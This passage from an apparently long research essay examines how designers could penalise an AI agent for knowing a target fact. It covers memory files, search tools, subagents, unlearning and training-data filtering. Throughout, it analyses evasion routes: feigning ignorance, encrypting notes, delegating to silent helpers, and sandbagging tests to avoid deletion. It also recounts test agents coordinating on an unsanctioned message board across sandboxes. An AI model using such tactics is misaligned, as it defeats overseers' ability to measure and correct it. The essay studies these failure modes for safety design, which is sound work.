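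Some paths were of little or no use. The random path didn't help the smallest agent, which earned 146 with it and 184 without. The researchers also trained neural networks, and in their statistical test, no smaller network with the misleading path beat a larger one without a path. Networks of every size still earned somewhat more on average with that path than without it, so it may have helped them without replacing any capacity.

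The number of weights in this experiment reflects more than memory. The simpler agents have one weight per pixel for each action, so an agent with 16 weights sees only a 4 × 4 patch of the image, and one with more weights sees more of its surroundings. Capacity here also includes room to learn a route, which is different from knowing a particular fact.

The agents' reward did not depend on storing anything, and the researchers stress that the effect was unintentional. In most versions the agents only read a path that someone else had drawn. In the version with the fading trail, an agent left marks wherever it went and later used them. The effect in that version was statistically significant for agents with 256 weights. Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can deliberately create artifacts to benefit from them later, and whether an agent would adapt its own capacity to the artifacts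 around it. A knowledge penalty would reward an agent for doing both.

### Memory files and search in language models

Developers give language-model agents tools for taking notes, so the agents don't have to discover note-taking themselves. The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes memory as a loop in which the agent writes information down, manages what it has stored and reads it back.

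*Memory tool*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a typical system. The model can create, read, edit and delete files in a directory that persists between conversations. Its standing instructions are to check this directory before doing anything else, record its progress there, and assume that its context might be reset at any moment. Here the cycle of writing, forgetting and reading has an ordinary purpose, which is to let the model continue its work after a reset.

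Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test on searches with many steps. Clearing old results out of the context improved performance by 29 percent, and clearing them while also giving the model memory files improved it by 39 percent. These are a company's figures for its own product. If they are roughly right, writing facts down and forgetting them would raise this kind of agent's task reward even without the penalty, so c, the task reward it loses by concealing knowledge, would be negative.

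In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured how much agents depend on stored facts. In one episode, a simulated user told the agent a fact, such as the amount of an agreed refund, and told it not to act yet. In a later episode, the agent needed that fact, and the researchers checked that neither the new instructions nor any tool would supply it. Agents without memory failed all of these later episodes. On the easiest tasks, agents with some form of memory succeeded in 55 to 100 percent. Storing extracted facts, one form of memory, added only about 0.02 cents to the cost of an easy customer-service episode.

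A stored fact doesn't always affect what an agent does. When a user had revised a fact, one system retrieved the latest version in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra think the true rate was somewhat higher, because their method missed some cases in which the agent had reworded the fact. Unlike Otto, these agents apparently don't accept their notes automatically. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether a system knows a user's stored preference and whether it acts on that preference.

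Search engines let an agent look up facts that it never wrote down. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models they tested finished training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, or 23 percent. With search, its accuracy on open questions was between 92 and 94 percent, not counting the questions it declined to answer. A prediction probe that switched off the search tool would therefore have rated the model as mostly ignorant of facts that it could nearly always get right when it could search.

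### What it costs to close the gap

The obvious remedy is to read the agent's notes, and text files are much easier to read than a neural network's internal states. Anthropic's memory tool leaves the files in the developer's own storage, and the company advises developers who want strong guarantees to strip out sensitive data before saving a file. Developers can also tell the model to record only what is relevant to a given topic. But the inspector has to recognize the target fact even when the notes only imply it, as readings from the electricity meter might. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes a system that automatically checks whether its notes cite their evidence and have a consistent structure, but it can't guarantee that the notes are correct or complete. An agent under a penalty could also encrypt its notes.

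Designers can inspect only the stores they know about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's test agents shared information on an unsanctioned message board during an attack on the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, which one of them had set up through an internal software cache. These agents were under no knowledge penalty.

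Wiping all storage between tasks removes the need to recognize notes on the target subject, but it also destroys the notes that the agent needs for its work. When Mishra and Mishra tested agents without memory, the agents failed every task that depended on an earlier episode. They still completed 83 to 100 percent of the other tasks, so a wipe would do little harm to an agent that only did unrelated tasks. *Memory as Asset* (2026) points out that agents without lasting memory can't build up knowledge across tasks or learn from experience. Designers might therefore prefer to wipe only the notes on the target subject, but they would then have to recognize those notes.

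A wipe also has to reach everything the agent can alter and later observe. A delivery robot might leave gates open to mark houses that are empty in the mornings, and nobody can reset a whole street every night. Designers could blur what the robot sees instead. Martin and colleagues prove that adding a little noise removes the artifacts from any environment, but only because they count something as an artifact only if it conveys information with complete certainty. If noise makes the robot misread the gate one time in ten, and the house is equally likely to be empty or not, the gate still provides about 0.53 bits of information about whether the house is empty. Noise heavy enough to make the gate useless as a note might also stop the robot from finding the door.

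The remaining remedy is to test the agent with its notes and tools attached. But if the agent has a search engine, its measured knowledge of any public fact will be high, whether or not it has ever looked the fact up. The penalty for public facts will then be the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to behave differently.

Designers could correct for this by testing the agent twice, once with its own notes and once with blank ones, and calculating K from the difference. An agent that had only been given a search engine would then get zero, and one with the location of the prize in its notes would get 1 bit. Designers also wouldn't have to find questions that a model can answer only by searching. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, gave up on guaranteeing that its questions required a search, because models differ in their training data.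 But the comparison would miss anything the agent had memorized, so designers would have to use it alongside the other measures. It would also miss any public fact in the agent's notes that the agent could find again by searching.

Tests with tools are noisy as well. In a preliminary experiment, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) gave four models web search while they estimated quantities, and overall their estimates became significantly worse. One model's median error rose by 140 percent. In the study by Walters and colleagues, one model endorsed an outdated claim about a footballer in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page among search results, but in none when that page was already in its prompt. A low score with tools may therefore mean only that the model searched badly. Designers could take the higher of the scores with and without tools, though they would have to run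 the test twice.

An agent that loses points for a high reading can also avoid opening its notes during the test. Designers could respond by giving the notes to an unpenalized model and asking it the questions. This seems practical, since *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* reports that different models can use the memory organized by one agent. But the other model would fail if the agent encrypted its notes and kept the key in its own memory.

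## What if another agent does the knowing?

Someone has to read a note before it is useful, but another agent can learn a fact and act on it without ever mentioning it. An agent under a knowledge penalty might therefore rely on a *subagent* (another agent that it builds, instructs or commissions) to know the target fact. Writers on AI safety have studied this way of evading impact penalties, which lower an agent's score for changing the world more than its task requires.

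### Penalizing what an agent could do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose an impact penalty called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task, and penalize any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. In state s, the penalty for action a is based on

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

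Qᵢ(s,a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal. ∅ means doing nothing. The designers divide this sum by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, multiply the result by λ and subtract it from the task reward. A factory robot that smashes a machine can no longer make many kinds of product, so many of the terms change. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects.

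The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down can pursue almost any goal better by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would permit this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

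The designers also have to decide what to compare the agent's situation with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that the obvious choices create bad incentives. If the penalty compares the situation with the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If it compares the situation with a world where the agent never acted (the *inaction baseline*), a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

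A *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the agent's last action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking several steps after the robot puts it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen over the following steps if the agent did nothing more.

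### Armstrong's two buttons

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, imagines a robot, A, on a grid with a blue button and a red button. A earns its task reward when any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary goal is for a robot to step on the red button. In the simplest version, the designers use the inaction baseline and penalize only gains in ability. A starts eight moves from the red button, so it incurs a penalty whenever it could get the red button pressed in fewer than eight moves.

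Suppose each move of delay takes a tenth off the reward. At the start, A is eight moves from the red button, which is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 to it. One move away, the button is worth 0.9, so standing there would incur a penalty of 0.47 before weighting. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the penalty is weighted heavily, A takes a long, winding corridor that never brings it within eight moves of the red button.

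A can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. The second robot passes right beside the red button, but A gets no penalty because A itself is still eight moves away. The formula counts what A could do and treats the second robot as part of A's surroundings.

Using a subagent to evade the penalty fails if the subagent obeys A. When the subagent is beside the red button, A can shout "go south" and the subagent will press the button on the next turn. Having this option increases A's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal, so A incurs the penalty. To avoid it, A has to give up some control over the subagent.

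The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the short corridor ran across the red button, the subagent would press it on the way, and A could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. The penalty would then rise as the subagent approached. So the penalty stops A from being able to get the red button pressed, but it stops the subagent only from actually pressing it.

Armstrong's earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, shows why the difference matters. In its example, a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, and it permanently gains that power by stepping into one of several glowing alcoves. The penalty keeps A two moves away from the alcoves. But A can build a subagent that walks into one, gains the power to teleport anywhere, and uses it to reach the blue button.

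A can't use an independent subagent to get around a penalty on *losing* abilities. If it gives the subagent its only legs, for example, it can no longer reach the red button itself, so it incurs the penalty unless the subagent still obeys it. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker.

Armstrong's general diagnosis applies even without subagents. The penalty is defined by the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can evade it by restricting those actions. If A could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without gaining the ability to reach it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that an agent could persuade a human to act for it. Armstrong worked out his examples by hand and gave a mathematical argument for the general case. The examples and argument show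 that the loophole exists, but not that a trained system would find it.

### Would the designers notice the building work?

Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under the stepwise baseline, A can build a subagent and then do nothing forever. Doing nothing is also the baseline, so A never incurs another penalty.

A commenter replied that a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts fails to penalize any delayed effect, so the argument should address a baseline with rollouts. With rollouts, the designers compare a future in which A builds the subagent and then stops with one in which A never builds it. The commenter conceded that A would still incur no penalty in Armstrong's example, partly because the subagent never goes to the red button. But A can avoid the penalty only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and the designers can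 choose goals that a subagent is bound to achieve. For example, they could add an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. The world stays in that state if A builds nothing but soon leaves it if A builds a subagent, so A incurs a penalty for building one.

Armstrong answered that the rollouts merely create an inaction baseline that begins when the subagent does, so his earlier results apply. The subagent still can't press the red button, but it can learn to teleport. He also thought the proposal required a general way to identify subagents, which he suspected was impossible. The commenter disagreed, saying the designers only need to recognize the starting state, which seems right for this proposal.

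Armstrong's better point was that a penalty for building a subagent will deter A only if some alternative scores better once all the penalties are counted. Designers who want any work done have to set λ low enough for some useful action to be worthwhile, and building a subagent may be the one with the smallest penalty. The commenter's extra reward doesn't remove this problem, since the world also leaves its starting state when A does the job itself.

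The commenter agreed that the comparison matters and described a case where building a subagent could reduce the total penalty. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize every turn of the wheel. The inaction baseline doesn't penalize these turns, and an agent can in effect switch to that baseline by building a subagent.

### A helper that answers and a helper that acts

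Armstrong's argument is about power, so applying it to knowledge is an inference. Like a power measure, a knowledge measure usually refers to one particular agent. If K measures A's knowledge, what another agent knows doesn't count unless A learns it.

A again faces two closed boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1 point, but this time it commissions a helper, B, that can see inside them. If A asks B where the prize is and opens the box B names, the location is briefly in A's memory, just as it is after A reads a note. If A never asks and lets B open the box instead, a probe of A's memory won't find the location.

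Designers could allow for this by measuring what A *could find out by asking*. This is much like attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, to name the right box. A can expect to be right half the time without B and can always be right with B, so the measure gives 1 bit even if A never asks.

Now suppose that B opens the right box out of A's sight and never reveals where the prize was. A still gets the prize, but the measure gives zero because no question would tell A the location.

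| Arrangement | Bits in A's memory | Bits A could get by asking | Bits A and B hold together | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B answers, and A asks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B would answer, but A lets it open the box without asking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B opens the box and never answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B has to refuse indirect requests for the prize's location as well as direct questions. If A could order B to ring a bell whenever the prize was on the left, A could learn the location from the bell. Armstrong's robot had to give up control of its subagent, and A has to give up every form of access that would reveal the location. A can still see its score, because the score is 1 whichever box held the prize.

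A might also be able to delay B's knowledge. In Armstrong's example, A programs the subagent to do nothing until it sees that A is *not* pursuing the auxiliary goal. Similarly, A could program B to look inside the boxes only after A has passed up its last chance to ask. A measure based on what would happen if A asked would then correctly show that B had nothing to tell.

Even an agent that genuinely disliked knowing the location could accept this arrangement, just as it could accept the prize-sensing device described earlier. But because A doesn't know the location, it can't check B's choice or combine the location with other things it knows. This hardly matters when the task is to open a box. A delivery robot that had to schedule its whole round by when people were out, though, would have to hand over most of the planning, and the cost of concealment, c, might then be high.

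### Measuring the whole group

The obvious remedy is to measure A and B together, which has a precedent in the study of human work. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins (1995) argues that researchers can study an airliner's cockpit as a single cognitive system made up of the pilots, their instruments and their documents. He had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit.

His example is a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 coming in to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend movable surfaces on the wings at the right speeds, or the wings may stop producing enough lift. These speeds depend on the plane's weight, so about half an hour before landing, the crew reads the weight from a display and turns to the matching card in a booklet. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the surfaces retracted and a landing speed of 128 knots with them fully extended.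 The pilots put the card where both can see it and set small markers at the right speeds on both airspeed dials. Later, each pilot checks the markers on both dials against the card.

Hutchins calls the booklet a long-term memory of the cockpit system. He points out that an observer can see the card and the markers and hear the conversation, but can only infer what is in a pilot's head. If a quiz found that one pilot couldn't recall the number 227, that would be poor evidence that the plane would fly at the wrong speed. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, says that Hutchins's approach improved on studies of individual pilots but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system.

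A measure of the whole group would detect the silent helper, because A and B together hold 1 bit. The measure has to consider their memories jointly, because each memory measured alone gives zero if A keeps a random key and B keeps the matching stored bit, as in the earlier example of a fact in two pieces.

Designers must also decide how to treat facts the group would know anyway. Suppose A hires a locksmith who already knows where the prize is. If the designers count everything the locksmith knows, A may also lose points for dealing with a well-informed customer. If they subtract what everyone would have known had A done nothing, K is zero, and A benefits from the fact without anyone learning anything. The designers would then need to know why A chose this locksmith.

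The cockpit avoids many of these difficulties because regulations and airline policy largely determine its crew, documents and procedures. An agent under a knowledge penalty might choose its own partners, and it would gain by choosing ones the designers didn't count.

### What a bank knows

Under the American doctrine of *collective knowledge*, a court can attribute to a company what its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, Judge Bownes (1987) describes a customer, James McDonough, who withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times, each time by handing a single teller several checks for less than $10,000 each. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and this bank did not report these.

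The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts of willfully failing to report, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. McDonough was acquitted, as were two former head tellers. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a summary of the case, gives two grounds for finding a company guilty of such a willful violation, the collective knowledge of its employees and flagrant indifference to its legal obligations. On the first ground, if one employee knows about a large withdrawal and another knows that the bank must report it, the bank can count as knowing both.

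The bank argued on appeal that the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly about willfulness and that the evidence didn't show any. Critics of the doctrine object that it can let a court combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty state of mind that nobody had. If the two employees never spoke, it is odd to say that the bank *willfully* broke the rule.

The same objection applies to a joint measure of two AI agents. If A has the key and B has the stored bit but they never communicate, the measure gives 1 bit, although neither can use the fact. Designers might reasonably penalize this anyway, since one message would let one of the agents work out the fact. But they would be penalizing the risk that an agent learns the fact, rather than knowledge anyone could already act on.

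The law also has a different purpose from a knowledge penalty. It is meant to ensure that the bank knows what it must report, and a bank that can't use its employees' ignorance as an excuse has a reason to bring their knowledge together. A knowledge penalty is meant to stop the group from having the fact at all, so its members have a reason to move the fact outside the group.

Bank customers have used a similar tactic to get around the reporting rule. Bownes cites a case in which a man obtained more than $100,000 a day by sending several people to 19 bank locations to buy checks for less than $10,000 each. A court held that he had not made a reportable transaction. The Treasury has since required banks to add up each customer's transactions for the day. But to apply that rule, a bank must recognize which transactions belong to the same customer. Designers who measure a group's knowledge must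 likewise recognize which agents belong to the group.

### Is a boulder a subagent?

Armstrong considers extending the impact penalty to cover what the subagent could do. A subagent beside the red button seems like it "could" turn south and press it. But A might have built a mindless machine that only goes straight, or just set a boulder rolling down the corridor. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning, and programming does the same for the machine. Armstrong sees no clear way to say that one of them could have pressed the button and the other couldn't.

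Knowledge raises the same problem. Suppose A puts the two closed boxes on a balance. The box with the prize is always heavier, so it sinks, hits a catch and falls open. The balance's position carries 1 bit of information about where the prize is, but few people would call the balance an agent or say that it knows anything. If designers count only what agents know, A can evade the penalty by using a balance instead of another agent. If they count the information in every object, they must also count what Flint's rock carries about human affairs.

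A commenter on Armstrong's post compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son, Carl, breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including Carl's age, and the commenter expected that a robust impact measure would also need to use details of its particular environment. Another commenter called responsibility a red herring and thought simple measures could scale to complex environments.

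Some impact measures give the same penalty whether A or a subagent caused a change. Naiff and Goel describe one called "twenty billion questions", which tracks a huge number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalizes the agent when these facts differ from what they would otherwise have been. The closest equivalent for a knowledge penalty would measure how far the outcome depends on the target fact, regardless of who or what causes that outcome. It would catch the balance, but it would measure actions and their effects, not what anyone knows.

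### Can the agent trust its helper?

An agent that delegates must get the helper to do what it wants. If it trains a new helper, it faces much the same difficulty that its designers faced in training the agent. A silent helper makes this harder, because the agent can't ask about the target fact to check whether the helper is doing its job.

Suppose B opens the right box with probability t and otherwise gets A nothing, and that commissioning B lowers A's score by 0.1. A averages 0.5 without help, so it should use B whenever t is greater than 0.6. But if a disloyal B would also lower A's score by 20 points, A should use B only when t is above about 0.98. The need for trust therefore protects designers best when a bad helper could seriously harm the agent.

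A could copy itself instead of training a new helper. Whether the copy is willing to learn the target fact depends on how the designers defined K. If each agent loses points for its own measured knowledge, the copy has the same reason as A to avoid open knowledge. But if K always measures the original A's knowledge, the copy can share A's goal exactly and still learn the fact without a penalty. In a comment on the teleporting example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong makes the same point about impact penalties, which apply to the first agent even when the subagent has the same goal. Designers can prevent this by making K apply to any copy as well as to the original.

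They can also watch for an agent that starts training or hiring helpers, which is probably easier to notice than a change in its internal code. But A doesn't need a loyal helper if a simple mechanism, such as a balance scale, will do. A can test the scale with a few weights before using it, and the scale has no goals that could conflict with A's.

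## Does keeping information away work better than penalizing it?

An agent feigns ignorance, keeps notes or relies on a helper because the target fact is both available and useful. Instead of penalizing knowledge, designers could make the fact harder to get, by deleting it after training or never supplying it. They could also give the agent a task in which the fact doesn't help.

### Deleting what a model has learned

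*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer has certain information. Researchers choose a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. In gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, further training minimizes

αL_retain − L_forget

where L_retain and L_forget are the model's errors on the two sets and α sets how much the retained material matters. This is another knowledge penalty, though researchers apply it only briefly, to a model that already has the knowledge. If R is −L_retain and K is −L_forget, minimizing this expression is the same as maximizing R − λK with λ equal to 1/α.

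K here depends only on how well the model predicts certain text. Training can lower K by destroying the information or by stopping the model from using it, and the score is the same either way. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these removal and suppression, and say that many existing methods only suppress the information. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods which change a model's weights generally rely on the assumption that its answers to test questions are a good enough sign of what information it still holds.

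*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines information as fully removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had fully unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training.

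Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed the information, this retraining should not have brought back the 157.

Retraining recovered most of the unlearned information. The researchers tested gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal states toward a random pattern whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject. They set each method so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on other material. For facts from the model's original training, the retrained models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned anything. Even when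 the researchers strengthened RMU until it ruined the model's other abilities, retraining still recovered many of the dates.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had just taught the model. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35 percent of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31 percent after the same retraining, so there was probably little left to recover. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

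The test can detect surviving knowledge but can't prove that none remains. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a model hides each fact in a separate part of its network, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the rest. It also doesn't work for a single fact, or for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent pieces.

Later work mostly confirms that unlearning is fragile. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the abilities that RMU had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that training a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo unlearning, and that researchers don't yet understand why.

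*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made some progress by changing each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Its test retrains each model on a tenth of the forgotten material, then measures how much of an answer the model must be given to produce the rest. The new updates left less to recover with every unlearning objective tested. In the best case, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the material, which is the right standard for unlearning.

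### Leaving it out of the training data

That standard suggests a more direct method, which is to remove the information before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for a potentially dangerous area of biology. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect. Their strong filter removed every suspect document, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version passed the suspect documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which checked their full text and kept nearly half. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

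O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On the standard four-choice test of the subject, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a test that scores each answer separately, so that a model can't compare the options. On that test the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

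Filtering also withstood attempts to teach the models the missing subject, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. This was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal states when it reads about a chosen subject.

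However, the filtered models could still use information about a subject they didn't know. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract but hardly at all without it. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text. An agent with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what its designers had filtered out. Designers who control the tool could also take advantage of this by giving trusted users a version of the agent that can look the subject up.

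In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing the unlearning method RMU.

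The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. This ability helped when the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, because a model can refuse a subject it merely recognizes. It also means an agent can be ignorant of a subject and still know what to look up.

Designers can combine filtering with a penalty. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents in occasional training steps that made the model *worse* at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical research a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the counts in millions.

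| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with a penalty during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the penalty multiplied the retraining needed by about 20, while RMU multiplied it by about 1.5. Performance on general text hardly changed, though the models did somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. This is good evidence that adding a penalty to filtering can help, but it doesn't show whether the penalized models had less medical knowledge or were only slower to learn it. And 2 million tokens is still very little, about 0.01 percent of the model's original training.

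It is also far less than the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted, but the two figures aren't comparable. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions on the subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the wording of research papers, which a model can probably get better at just by picking up their style.

### Why narrow exclusions leak

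Filtering out all of medicine also removes most of the information a model might use to work out a missing medical fact. Excluding a single fact while keeping everything around it is harder, because the model might work it out from what remains.

Yudkowsky's AI mathematician, which must never learn whether 333 is prime, is the extreme case. Even if the designers stop it from adding up the digits or multiplying 3 by 111, it can subtract 3 from 333 and notice that 330 is 3 × 110. They have to block every derivation, and an AI that can't do any of these sums would be a poor mathematician.

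*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a fact as *deeply* unlearned if nobody could deduce it from what the model still knows, using a given set of rules. If the model has lost the fact but kept premises that imply it, the unlearning is superficial. Removing one premise is enough to block one derivation, but a fact with several independent derivations requires removing a premise from each.

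The premises can reveal the fact without proving it. In an example from *UIPE* (2025), a model has unlearned that a patient called John has diabetes but still knows that he needs regular insulin injections. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports a real case, in which a model had apparently unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still knew that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned the building. Another language model could infer the missing fact from these two, although they don't strictly imply it.

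More recently, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) traces a target fact back to the facts that support it and tries to remove only those. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether unlearned facts return through six types of logical inference. But some supporting facts are too useful to remove. Suppose designers don't tell a delivery robot when each household is out. The robot can work out those hours from its failed deliveries, which it has to remember so that it can try again.

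The inference can also happen during training, without any visible reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, and a few more are enough to locate it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and made the distances slightly inexact. No single statement revealed that the city was Paris, but the trained model could answer questions about its country and food. Across five unknown cities, the model gave the right name 56 percent of the time.

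In another task, the models saw only the results of coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the probabilities a trained model gave showed which of the two coins it had seen. So a model can combine evidence from more than a hundred documents, even when a filter would have no reason to remove any one of them.

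Treutlein and colleagues built special datasets for these tasks, and their models often failed when the hidden pattern was complicated. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, which suggests that the ability improves as models do.

A model can also draw inferences about itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained to choose the risky option in a series of decisions. When asked about themselves, some could report that they were risky. This is a problem for Garcia's oblivious agent, which is supposed to stay ignorant of its own goal, because the training that gives an agent a goal is also evidence of what the goal is.

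Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that filtering works only if designers identify nearly all the data behind an ability. In the filtering experiments, however, imperfect filters still left models almost ignorant of a broad subject. This suggests that designers can tolerate mistakes at the edges if they remove a wide area of knowledge, but that the model also loses some useful knowledge next to it.

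### What an ignorant agent could still gain

Studies of unlearning and filtering mostly focus on a person who retrains a published model. An agent that can search, or that keeps learning while it works, might also recover the knowledge on its own, and it would still have a reason to, because withholding a fact does not make it less valuable.

Let g be the points an agent gives up to find the target fact, which in the two-box example is the prize's location. There, the fact is worth 0.5 points (v) and hiding it lowers the score by 0.1 (c). Suppose designers have withheld the location so well that g is 0.45.

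| Arrangement | Stay ignorant | Learn openly | Learn and hide it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone (λ = 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Learn and hide it |
| Withholding alone | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Learn openly |
| Withholding and penalty | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.45 | Stay ignorant |

If designers only withhold the information, the agent still finds the prize, because g is less than v. But it isn't penalized for knowing, so it would lose 0.1 points by hiding what it knows and gain nothing. Designers can therefore test the agent to see whether their precautions have failed, and the result is much more trustworthy than it would be under a penalty.

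With both methods, ignorance is the best choice, which no penalty could achieve alone when hiding lowered the score by only 0.1. In general, ignorance wins when

g + min(c, λk) > v

where λk is again the penalty for learning openly. If the fact becomes easier to find, and g drops to 0.35, learning in secret scores 0.55 and is the best choice again. So adding a penalty to withholding is a gamble. It can deter an agent that would otherwise have gone looking for the fact, but if it fails to deter the agent, the designers are less likely to find out.

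Filtering should raise g more than unlearning does, because an unlearned model often still contains the information. Ordinary training on some other task may bring it back, even if the agent has no incentive to recover it. Neither method raises g much for a public fact if the agent has an unrestricted search engine.

Unlearning can also act as a penalty. Suppose designers regularly test the agent and delete any forbidden knowledge they find. If the agent expects to use a forbidden fact ten more times, gaining 0.5 points each time, revealing it now would lower the agent's future score by 5 points. An agent that cares about future rewards then has a reason to sandbag on the tests. Designers could avoid this by deleting on a fixed schedule, whatever the tests show.

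### Making the fact worthless

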